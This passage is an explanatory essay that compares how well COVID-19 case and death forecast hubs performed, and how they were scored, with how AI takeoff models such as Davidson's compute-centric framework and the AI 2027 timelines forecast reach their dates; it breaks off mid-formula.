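# What the record of COVID-19 forecasting teaches about models of AI takeoff

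## What is being compared, and how is a forecast scored?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams published predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Most covered the next few weeks, and some extended as far as a year. Two American projects collected these predictions in a common format, and researchers later compared them with what happened. Their evaluations form an unusually large record of experts predicting a fast-growing process in real time.

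Models of AI takeoff estimate when AI systems will be able to do all the intellectual work that people now do, or far surpass people at it, and how quickly the last stretch of that change will go. Like epidemic models, they deal with compounding growth and with people who may change course along the way. Nobody can score them against past takeoffs because there have been none, which makes the COVID-19 record a tempting substitute. Few authors have directly compared epidemic forecasting with takeoff modeling, so most of the links between them are inferred by analogy.

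### How an epidemic grows

The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. While it stays constant above 1, growth is exponential, meaning that cases double in a fixed time.

A small uncertainty in that doubling time makes a large difference to the forecast. For early COVID-19 in Michigan, *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a best guess of 3.5 days and a plausible range of 3 to 4 days. At 3.5 days, cases double twelve times in six weeks, growing by a factor of 4,096. The factor is about 16,400 at 3 days and about 1,400 at 4 days, an elevenfold difference.

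No epidemic keeps doubling, because infection uses up the people it can infect. The standard way to write this down is the SIR model, which Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, set out in their review of the field. It divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). New infections move people from S to I at the rate βSI/N, where β reflects how often contacts pass on the disease. Recoveries move people from I to R at the rate γI. The number of infectious people therefore changes at the rate

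dI/dt = (R₀ × S/N − 1) × γI

Here R₀ = β/γ is the basic reproduction number, which applies when everybody is still susceptible. The reproduction number at a given moment is R₀ × S/N, so it falls as S falls. If R₀ = 2, infections rise until half the population has caught the disease, at which point the expression in brackets reaches zero. Infections then decline, but people keep catching the disease, and about 80% have had it by the time the epidemic ends.

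Huang and Morris point out that real reproduction numbers also change when people meet less often, governments impose distancing rules, or vaccines arrive, none of which this formula includes.

It is hard to tell from early data where the curve will bend. In the model that Brouwer and colleagues use for an established outbreak, case counts alone cannot separate the size of the population at risk from the share of infections that get reported. A large population with a low reporting rate produces the same case curve as a small population with a high one, but the two have very different amounts of growth left. When the team fitted the model to six weeks of Michigan data up to April 5, 2021, the data were consistent with both continued explosive growth and an early decline.

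The SIR model is the simplest compartmental model. Modelers extend it by adding compartments, such as one for people who carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on (the "exposed", which turns SIR into SEIR), or by separating age groups and regions. These models are mechanistic, meaning that their equations represent how the disease spreads. Statistical models instead use patterns in past data. An autoregressive model, for example, predicts next week's count from the counts of recent weeks. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a June 2020 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the same two categories. Both types were common. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* found that about half of the more than 70 groups on a list kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used conventional SEIR-type models.

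Modelers can use a compartmental model to estimate what would happen if people halved their contacts, because contacts are a quantity they can change in the model. But each added compartment means more parameters to estimate from the same limited data. Statistical models need less theory about the disease, but many of the usual time-series methods work only if the statistical properties of the series stay stable over time, and in an epidemic they often don't.

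### Two hubs and two kinds of statement

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format, combines them and scores them. The CDC had run one for influenza, called FluSight, since 2013. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes how that experience shaped the COVID-19 hub.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020 as a partnership between the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Any team could take part, using any method, if it submitted forecasts in the right file format. Teams forecast reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the country and its states, and also forecast cases for counties. The hub accepted forecasts that looked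 further ahead, but its combined forecasts covered 1 to 4 weeks. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million individual predictions.

Each prediction had an exact target. A "1 week ahead" forecast of deaths submitted between October 6 and October 12, 2020 referred to the deaths authorities reported between October 10 and October 17. Every file also carried a time stamp, so no team could secretly change a forecast later.

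Every week the hub combined the submissions into a single forecast, called an ensemble. In one version, the ensemble's value at each probability level was the median of all the teams' values at that level. The hub also produced a baseline, a simple forecast used as a reference. Its median stayed at the latest observed value for every week ahead, and its spread was based on the size of past weekly changes.

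The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub followed in December 2020, to address planning questions months ahead. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, count 16 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, 14 of which the hub released. Between four and nine teams took part in each round and projected 12 to 52 weeks ahead. In every round except the first, the organizers chose two uncertain factors and set two levels for each, giving four scenarios. In the Omicron rounds, one factor was how readily the variant spread and the other was how severe the illness was. For most factors, the organizers aimed to bracket the real value between a low and a high assumption. Every team then ran its own model under all four scenarios.

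The hubs collected different kinds of statement. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with all uncertainty about the future included. A scenario projection is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. Written as probabilities, a scenario projection gives P(outcome | scenario), the chance of each outcome given the scenario. To turn a set of scenario projections into a forecast, someone must also supply the probability of each scenario:

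P(outcome) = sum over all scenarios of P(outcome | scenario) × P(scenario)

Four scenarios without probabilities are not a forecast, and they rarely cover every possibility. Howerton and colleagues add that there is no sharp distinction between scenarios and forecasts in practice. Forecasters also have to make assumptions about how people and viruses will behave.

Readers often mistake scenario projections for forecasts. A model from Imperial College London projected more than 2 million American deaths by October 2020 in a hypothetical scenario without social distancing. As GAO explains, that scenario did not occur, but critics could later cite the number as a gross error. Brouwer and colleagues defend their own work in the same way, arguing that a gap between projected and reported cases does not make the model wrong, since conditions may not have stayed as it assumed. Their median projection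 for Michigan four weeks after April 5, 2021, was 14,200 reported cases a day if nothing changed, but the actual counts fit a scenario in which transmission had dropped by 45%.

That defense is fair, but it is useful only if someone later checks whether the assumptions held. Otherwise, modelers can blame the scenario for any miss. Howerton and colleagues therefore split the error of a scenario projection into two parts: how far the assumptions were from reality, and how well the model would have done had the assumptions been right. A projection can also be close to the truth by luck, when errors in the assumptions and the model offset each other. An ordinary forecast is easier to judge because it has no conditions, so one can compare it directly with the outcome.

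### From a miss to a number

Forecasters usually express their uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. A 95% prediction interval of 800 to 1,200 cases leaves a 2.5% chance of fewer than 800 and a 2.5% chance of more than 1,200. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The 95% interval of a reliable forecast "should capture eventually reported cases 95% of the time" (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*). If coverage is well below 95%, the intervals were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident.

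Coverage alone is easy to game, since an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome but is useless as a forecast. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) repeat the usual rule in statistics in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, which is that a forecast should be as narrow as possible while its stated probabilities stay calibrated. A score that enforces both parts of this rule must penalize width as well as misses.

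The interval score does this. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for epidemic forecasts. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the interval, y the observed value, and α the probability that the interval leaves outside, so that α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. The score is

(u − l)
+ (2/α) × (l − y), if y is below l
+ (2/α) × (y − u), if y is above u

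Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so each case by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 points to the score, while each case of width adds one. Suppose one team gives the interval 800 to 1,200 and another gives 500 to 1,600.

| 95% interval | Score if 1,000 cases occur | Score if 1,500 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,200 | 400 | 12,400 |
| 500 to 1,600 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

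If 1,000 cases occur, both intervals contain the outcome and each team's score is the width of its interval. If 1,500 occur, the narrow interval misses by 300 cases, and its score is 400 + 40 × 300 = 12,400. The narrow interval therefore scores 700 points better than the wide one when 1,000 cases occur and 11,300 points worse when 1,500 occur. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrow interval would have the better average score only if 1,500 cases occurred less than about 6% of the time.

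The hub asked for more than one interval. For deaths and hospital admissions, teams submitted a median and eleven intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines them. With m for the median, K for the number of intervals and IS for the interval score of each, it is

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2) × IS over all K intervals] / (K + ½)

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the penalty, so a miss counts as the number of cases by which the outcome fell outside the interval, and the width of a 95% interval is divided by 40. Suppose the two teams above each gave only a median of 1,000 and their one interval. If 1,500 cases occur, the narrow forecast has a WIS of (250 + 310)/1.5, or about 373, and the wide one has (250 + 27.5)/1.5 = 185. If 1,000 occur, the scores are about 7 for the narrow forecast and 18 for the wide one. The WIS is in the units of the data,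 here cases, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error.

Bracher and colleagues stress that the WIS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than what they believe.

The WIS is not the only proper score, and the choice of score matters most when a forecast misses badly. The original paper compares two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one broad and centered on 60, the other narrower and centered on 80. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It favors the broad forecast, which gave 190 a slightly higher, though still tiny, probability. The WIS favors the narrower forecast, which was closer, by 88.9 to 105.3 (lower is better), according to figures that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) later supplied in *Correction*.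 Someone planning hospital beds may well prefer the closer forecast. The original paper suggests that the logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

Raw WIS values grow with the counts, so forecasts for New York score worse than forecasts for Vermont regardless of the forecaster's skill. Evaluators therefore use a relative WIS. For each pair of models, they take the ratio of average scores on the forecasts that both made, then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios. Lopez and colleagues also divide by the baseline's result, so a value below 1 means that a model beat the baseline. Howerton and colleagues do not do this in their main comparison, where 1 represents the average model. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the field's de facto standard.

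### Four terms from AI

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does a limited share of valuable cognitive work to AI that does all of it, or that far exceeds humans. This definition is deliberately loose because modelers choose different start and end points. One may count from when AI can do a fifth of this work, another from when AI can replace the programmers at an AI company. A forecast of a two-year takeoff is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which points it uses. Takeoff can also be fast or slow regardless of when it happens.

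Effective compute is the computing power used for AI, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power, and better methods get the same performance from a third of the computation, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Researchers can estimate computing power from chips and running time, but they have to infer efficiency gains by comparing how much computation older and newer methods need for the same result.

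AI R&D feedback is the loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. The loop's strength depends on how much each improvement accelerates the research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. As in an epidemic, the output of one round feeds the next. But an epidemic with a constant reproduction number has a constant doubling time, whereas a strong enough research loop would make the doubling time shrink.

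The METR time horizon, named after a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, is the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a collection of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against human time. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take a person two hours, the 50% time horizon is two hours. The AI may need far less time than that, or more. The time horizon is unrelated to a forecast horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is for.

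### When a COVID lesson applies

Takeoff models and epidemic models share some mathematics, but a finding about COVID-19 forecasts applies to AI only if its cause is present there too. For example, epidemic growth slows even if nobody changes behavior, because each infection removes a susceptible person. AI progress doesn't use up susceptible people. It may run short of chips, electricity or ideas that are still easy to find, but predicting whether and when that will happen requires evidence about those inputs, which the SIR model doesn't provide.

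## How accurate were the short-term COVID-19 forecasts?

The US hub's combined forecasts of deaths were fairly accurate up to four weeks ahead. Its forecasts of cases were much less reliable, and from late 2020 on they failed as each large wave grew. Both were least accurate when the trend was changing, which is when hospitals and governments most needed accurate forecasts.

### Deaths and cases in the United States

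*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths made between late April 2020 and late October 2021. It included the 28 models, among them the hub's own ensemble and baseline, that had submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of those 79 weeks. Eighteen of the 28 beat the baseline's forecast of no change.

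The ensemble did best, with a relative weighted interval score (WIS) of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals did so 53% of the time. No other model came as close to the stated probabilities at both levels. Three models' 95% intervals contained the outcome only about a third of the time.

Case forecasts did much worse. Teams submitted almost 15 million of them between July 2020 and December 2021, and Lopez and colleagues evaluated the 9.7 million that came from teams with regular and complete submissions. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. (The paper's abstract has most case forecasts outperforming the baseline, which doesn't fit the state-level count.)

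The case forecasters were also badly overconfident. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at the county, state or national level. For 95% intervals, the lowest coverage was 23%, and only LNQ-ens1's contained at least 90% of outcomes at all three levels. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, and its team reset the weights by hand each week. It also had the best scores on most measures, but the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model wasn't tested on the Delta and Omicron waves.

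Most teams' forecasts were less accurate for small places than for large ones. Lopez and colleagues think chance is the likely reason, since a few infections can change the course of an outbreak in a small county but hardly affect a national total. The lower accuracy made the forecasts less useful to local officials, who had the most use for local numbers.

Relative scores don't show how large the errors were. In *Researchers built dozens of COVID-19 forecasting models*, Chharia and Glorioso (2024) report percentage errors from their own study of the case models that the CDC published. Most models were off by just under 25% one week ahead and by about 50% four weeks ahead. More than two-thirds did worse than a forecast of no change, and a third did worse than a simple linear trend.

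### How accuracy changed with the forecast horizon

Europe had a similar hub, covering 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) scored the hub's first year of forecasts, from March 2021 to March 2022. The table shows error as a share of the baseline's error.

| Forecast | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
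|---|---|---|
| Cases, European ensemble | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths, European ensemble | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Deaths, best US model at each forecast horizon | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The European figures are medians across countries. The American figures are the lowest average WIS of any model divided by the baseline's average, which is 24.9/35.8 at one week and 39.9/70.1 at four weeks. The American figures are rougher because they don't adjust for forecasts that some teams skipped.

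Forecasts of American deaths got worse further ahead. Across all teams, the error was about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. But the error of the baseline, which assumed no change, nearly doubled over the same period, so the better models beat it by more at four weeks than at one.

European case forecasts started with a slightly larger lead than death forecasts and lost most of it by the fourth week. The ensemble's case intervals had about the right coverage one week ahead but became increasingly overconfident at longer horizons, while its 95% intervals for deaths stayed well calibrated throughout. In the United States, Lopez and colleagues also found that case forecasts had worse scores and coverage at four weeks than at one.

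Australia's forecasts were also less accurate at longer horizons. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases that they had made for the government between 2020 and 2022. Their error score, which works roughly like a percentage error but accounts for the whole forecast distribution, rose from 0.18 for the first week ahead to 0.50 for the fourth.

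Few teams forecast further ahead. Two teams in the American evaluation forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their average error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The biggest increase came from underprediction, as their forecasts had not allowed enough for deaths to rise again.

### Rising, peaking and falling

Averaging accuracy over many months hides how forecasts did in the weeks that mattered most, so Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to sort each state's weeks into four phases: increasing, peak, decreasing and nadir (the low point between waves). Most teams did worst while cases were increasing, when they generally forecast too few, and second worst while cases were decreasing, when they generally forecast too many.

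Predictions of a clear increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be the peak. A model that extends the recent trend would make this mistake, because it keeps predicting growth until the counts stop rising.

The ensemble had the same problem. When the winter wave began in November 2020, its 95% intervals for state case counts one week ahead contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Coverage fell below 50% again while the Delta and Omicron waves were growing. In the last set of case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, most places' counts fell outside the 95% intervals at every forecast horizon.

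Death forecasts had a milder version of the same fault. In a few severe state waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, the ensemble forecast too few deaths as the waves rose and too many as they fell. Its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

Short-term forecasts did better in calmer conditions. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers January to April 2021, when restrictions in both countries were fairly stable. Many models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but they did poorly on the rebound in cases in March, when the more transmissible Alpha variant spread.

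A flat line is plainly wrong during a surge, but it could still beat professional modelers because its intervals were wider. Suppose a state reported 1,000 cases last week. A team predicts 1,300 cases four weeks from now, with a 95% interval of 1,200 to 1,400. The flat-line baseline has a median of 1,000 and a 95% interval of 200 to 1,800. If the state then reports 1,700 cases, the team's median is closer, but only the baseline's interval contains the result.

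The team's median missed by 400 cases and the baseline's by 700, but the outcome was 300 cases above the team's interval. Using only the median and this one interval, the team's WIS is (200 + 305)/1.5, or about 337. The baseline's is (350 + 40)/1.5 = 260, and lower is better. The team correctly forecast a rise but scored worse than the baseline because it was too sure how large the rise would be.

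Lopez and colleagues conclude that this is the only reason the baseline beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases. A model that lost to the baseline may therefore have had a better central forecast than the baseline's flat line, but a much worse estimate of uncertainty. For someone deciding how many hospital beds to keep free, misjudging the uncertainty can do more harm than a poor central forecast.

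### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

People who die of COVID-19 have usually been ill for weeks, and many are counted as cases before they die, so forecasters could use a rise in reported cases to anticipate a rise in deaths. Of the 28 models in the evaluation of death forecasts, 24 used case data as an input. Forecasters of cases had no comparable signal, because case reports were among the earliest signs of a change in transmission. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasts of hospital admissions in France also did well, and that those models generally used local case counts too.

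Sherratt and colleagues give further reasons why deaths were easier to forecast than cases. The delay between infection and death varies more from person to person than the delay between infection and a positive test. A spike in infections therefore produces a sharp rise in cases but a lower, longer rise in deaths, which is easier to predict. Countries also recorded deaths more consistently than cases, and the gradual spread of vaccination slowed changes in the death trend.

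Cases, by contrast, depend on very recent events. The serial interval, the time between one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect, is typically less than a week for COVID-19. Many of the people who will test positive next week already have the virus, but most of those who will test positive in four weeks do not. Their number depends on several more rounds of infection, and the spread of a variant or a change in people's habits can alter each round. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behavior would change during the forecast period.

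The American comparison slightly overstates the gap between death and case forecasts. The evaluation of death forecasts ended in October 2021, while the evaluation of case forecasts ran into December and included the start of Omicron, when case forecasts scored worst. But the gap also appeared in Europe, where the hub scored both over the same twelve months, including Omicron, and case forecasts still lost far more of their lead by the fourth week.

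An episode in Australia is better evidence for the value of an early signal, because the forecasters changed little besides adding the signal. On June 11, 2022, Moss and colleagues reported forecasts of falling cases in every state and territory, in line with the latest counts. Five days later they received genetic data from New South Wales that let them estimate how much faster the Omicron subvariant BA.5 spread than its predecessors. They added this estimate to their mechanistic models, and their next forecasts showed cases increasing everywhere, although reported cases were not yet rising. Cases began to increase later that month and peaked in July.

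Six months earlier, however, the same team's forecasts of the first Omicron wave consistently put the peak about two weeks too late. Moss and colleagues blame this partly on models that did not account for how poorly vaccines protected against Omicron. Rapid changes in testing and reduced contact during the school holidays added to the error.

Sewage can also give an early signal, since infected people shed the virus before they seek care. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 189 American treatment plants in which virus levels changed 2 to 12 days before hospital admissions did. This warning is useful but much shorter than a four-week forecast horizon. Lopez and colleagues say wastewater has also had mixed results in helping to estimate case counts.

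For AI takeoff, the equivalent of a case report would be an observable signal that precedes a jump in capability by a fairly predictable interval. Data center construction might be such a signal for computing power, but it is harder to think of one for the strength of AI R&D feedback. The COVID-19 studies cannot show whether such signals exist for AI.

### When the count itself changes

The hubs asked for forecasts of reported cases rather than infections. An infection became a reported case only if the person took a test and a laboratory or clinic passed on the result. Both steps changed during the pandemic as laboratories gained capacity and home tests spread. Many people who tested positive at home never told the authorities.

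Chharia and Glorioso point out that modelers who forecast reported cases have to predict future reporting errors as well as the disease. If authorities record 40% of infections in one month and 30% in the next, infections could grow by a third while reported cases stay the same. A modeler who predicted that growth perfectly but assumed a constant reporting rate would forecast cases less accurately than one who assumed no change.

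Authorities also revised their numbers, and some counties published several days' results together, which looked like a sudden burst of infections. Lopez and colleagues tested how much such problems affected their conclusions by repeating part of the analysis without the weeks whose counts later changed. They then did the same for weeks with outliers, about 3% of the weekly counts, and the weeks that followed them. Neither step changed the results much.

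So isolated data errors probably do not explain the poor results. But the test could not rule out a slow drift in the share of infections that became reported cases, because such a drift produces no outliers or revisions. Moss and colleagues had surveys of how many people with symptoms were getting tested, and suggest that this information was one reason their coverage recovered after the first Omicron wave. Cases were also rising and falling more slowly by then, so the surveys may explain only part of the improvement.

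### The CDC stops publishing case forecasts

The hub's leaders knew about these failures while the project was running. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) wrote in September 2021 that the ensemble had at times shown "very low accuracy", particularly when activity was rising or falling quickly, and especially for cases.

Three months later the CDC stopped posting the case forecasts. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom worked at the agency, say it did so because coverage was repeatedly low during surges. The CDC's archived page *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* gives February 2022 as the end date, perhaps because the agency first paused the forecasts and later ended them permanently.

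CDC ended its death forecasts in March 2023, while forecasts of hospital admissions continued. The agency called its ensembles among the most reliable forecasts over time in the notice announcing the change, *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023), but warned readers not to use them for decisions about whether or when a trend would change rapidly.

### Has forecasting improved since?

Progress since then has been modest, and turning points are still the weak spot. One attempt to fix them builds on the fact that an epidemic runs out of people to infect, which most statistical models leave out. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, take any existing forecast and shrink it as the predicted total grows:

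adjusted forecast = original forecast × exp(−θ × sum of the forecast counts)

The parameter θ sets how much the method adjusts the forecast. If θ times the sum is 0.1, the forecast drops by about 10%, and if it is 0.5, by about 39%. The method uses the θ that would have made past forecasts most accurate. When the team applied the method to the US hub's past ensemble forecasts of hospital admissions, from June 2021 to May 2023, accuracy improved by 5.2% overall and by 10% in the periods before and during peaks.

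The method is less useful for something happening for the first time. In the team's simulated epidemic with two waves, the best θ was zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so until then the adjusted forecast was identical to the ordinary one. The adjustment helped mainly in the second wave. By analogy, a takeoff model corrected for slowdowns using only its own past errors would get no correction until a slowdown had started.

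Google researchers used AI to write forecasting software. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, guided by how well each version scores. For US hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble, or about 10% less error.

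This was a retrospective test using data available on May 1, 2025, so the system may have benefited from corrections that the hub's teams did not have when they submitted their forecasts. The disease had also become more familiar. In a further experiment, the team had the system merge pairs of existing models. The two models that appeared most often in the successful hybrids were an autoregressive one and a simple one based on averages of past seasons, which forecasters did not have for COVID-19 in 2020.

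Real-time results from New Zealand are less encouraging about turning points. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) covers 20 weekly rounds of 28-day forecasts between May and September 2025. The COVID-19 forecasts were still slow to pick up the rise at the start of the season, but then followed the data reasonably well in all but a few rounds. The intervals for COVID-19, influenza and the other targets were, if anything, a little too wide, so this system did not show the overconfidence of earlier forecasts.

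These studies cover different targets, countries and stages of the disease, so they don't yield a single rate of improvement. None shows forecasters reliably predicting a change of direction from case or admission counts alone. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* still treats it as generally accepted that forecast accuracy falls rapidly beyond a month.

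### Was the effort wasted?

Some critics think most of the forecasting effort was wasted. They argue that the models worked when anyone could have extended the curve, and failed when the virus or people's behavior changed. Next week's cases are largely caught from people who already have the virus, so predicting them takes little theory. Predicting further ahead requires knowing what will change, which the models mostly didn't include. The American hub alone received case forecasts from 67 teams, whose researchers could have worked on something else.

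The hubs' own evaluations support much of this criticism, and the critics are close to right about case forecasts three or four weeks ahead. Sherratt and colleagues write that case forecasts more than two weeks ahead are reliable only if transmission and detection stay stable, which they often did not.

Short-term forecasts of deaths had an error 39% below the baseline's, a substantial improvement that held up over 18 months that included several waves. But deaths lag behind infections, so a good forecast of deaths comes too late to prevent many of the infections that cause them. So although the forecasts of deaths were the most accurate, they were not the most useful for deciding when to act. They could still help with planning staff and supplies.

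Cramer and colleagues also warn against judging models only by their forecasts at turning points. A model that predicted a surge every week would score well in an evaluation restricted to surges, but it would be useless to a hospital, whose staff would soon learn to ignore it. Because turning points are rare, a fair evaluation also has to count the false alarms in all the other weeks, though this doesn't make the missed surges any less serious.

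Lopez and colleagues, who worked on the hub, conclude that its case forecasts were not reliable as a single indicator but could still help when read together with current cases, hospital admissions, deaths and estimates of the reproduction number. They also found that the ensemble failed at key times but was still among the most reliable forecasts available, because many individual models failed worse. Without a hub, officials might have relied on one of those weaker models.

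Whether that made the forecasts worth producing depends on what officials would have done without them, and the evaluations measured only accuracy. Moss and colleagues report that their BA.5 forecast helped convince Australian health officials that the fall in cases would not last. The critics doubt this kind of benefit, and the evidence for it comes from the forecasters, who lacked the capacity to formally assess how officials interpreted their reports.

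## How do models of AI takeoff reach their dates and speeds?

A model of AI takeoff needs a measure of what AI can do now, a level of capability that counts as the endpoint, and an estimate of how fast AI will get from one to the other. Most models also include feedback, in which AI speeds up AI R&D and progress accelerates. Modelers can measure current capability and the recent pace of progress reasonably well. Nobody has observed how far away the endpoint is or how strong the feedback will be, so modelers have to judge both, and the dates depend heavily on those judgments. COVID-19 forecasters also faced unknowns, but they knew what next week's count would measure.

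### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) measured the distance in computing power. Its model builds on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain to estimate how much computation training human-level AI would take.

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year. Actual use could lag far behind. Davidson guessed that takeoff would last about three years, but that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%.

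The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's median guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP (single steps of arithmetic) with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that training AI to do 20% of those tasks would take a ten-thousandth as much, and the model interpolates the amounts for shares in between.

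The length of takeoff depends directly on this gap of 10,000 times, and the evidence for it is thin. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Training an AI model three times as large on three times as much data takes roughly ten times as much computation, so the gap might be as small as 10 times. It might also be larger, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others and might automate a fifth of the economy's tasks long before the rest. People may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that came nowhere near automating the others. Davidson's full report for the funder Open Philanthropy treats any gap from about 10 to about 100 million times as plausible.

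Davidson then worked out how fast developers would cross the gap, in steps of increasing detail:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The rough calculation divides the size of the gap by the yearly growth in effective compute. A gap of 10,000 is four factors of ten, and effective compute would grow by about half a factor of ten per year, so closing the gap would take about 8 years. Growth would start faster but slow down once developers could no longer claim a larger share of the world's AI chips. The full model adds investment bottlenecks, which lengthen the estimate to 12 years.

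AI R&D feedback then cuts the 12 years to 5. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more software and hardware research tasks and both fields improve faster, though the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the speedup. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of research tasks would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3, and automating 40% by a factor of 1.8.

The last step, from 5 years to 3, comes from letting the inputs vary. A very large gap is impossible if full automation is easy, so the simulated gaps were smaller on average than the best guess. In some simulations, AI research was also easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years and another tenth lasted more than 12.5. The median rises from 2.9 to 4.3 years if takeoff is counted from the automation of 20% of AI research instead of 20% of the whole economy's tasks.

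Some inputs came from data. Estimates of the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency in image recognition ran from 10 to 16 months, and computation per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years. The training requirement and the gap were judgments, as was the assumption that spending would rise quickly once AI's value became obvious. When Davidson lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from about 25% to about 40%. The model leaves out training data and the delay between developing an AI and using it.

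Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So errors in even the measurable inputs moved the date by a decade or more.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

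By 2025 modelers could extrapolate a direct measure of progress, the METR time horizon. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used it to estimate when AI could replace the programmers at a leading AI company. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

The endpoint is a "superhuman coder". A company that had one could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI programmers as it has human research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

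The simpler of the two methods starts from the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 15 minutes, and extends the trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Estimates of that length varied widely. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were like real work and the best people set the times, but raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tests differ from those conditions. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

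Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. METR had found about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, so they were weighing a long trend against a faster recent one with few data points. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

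### A curve that reaches infinity

On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

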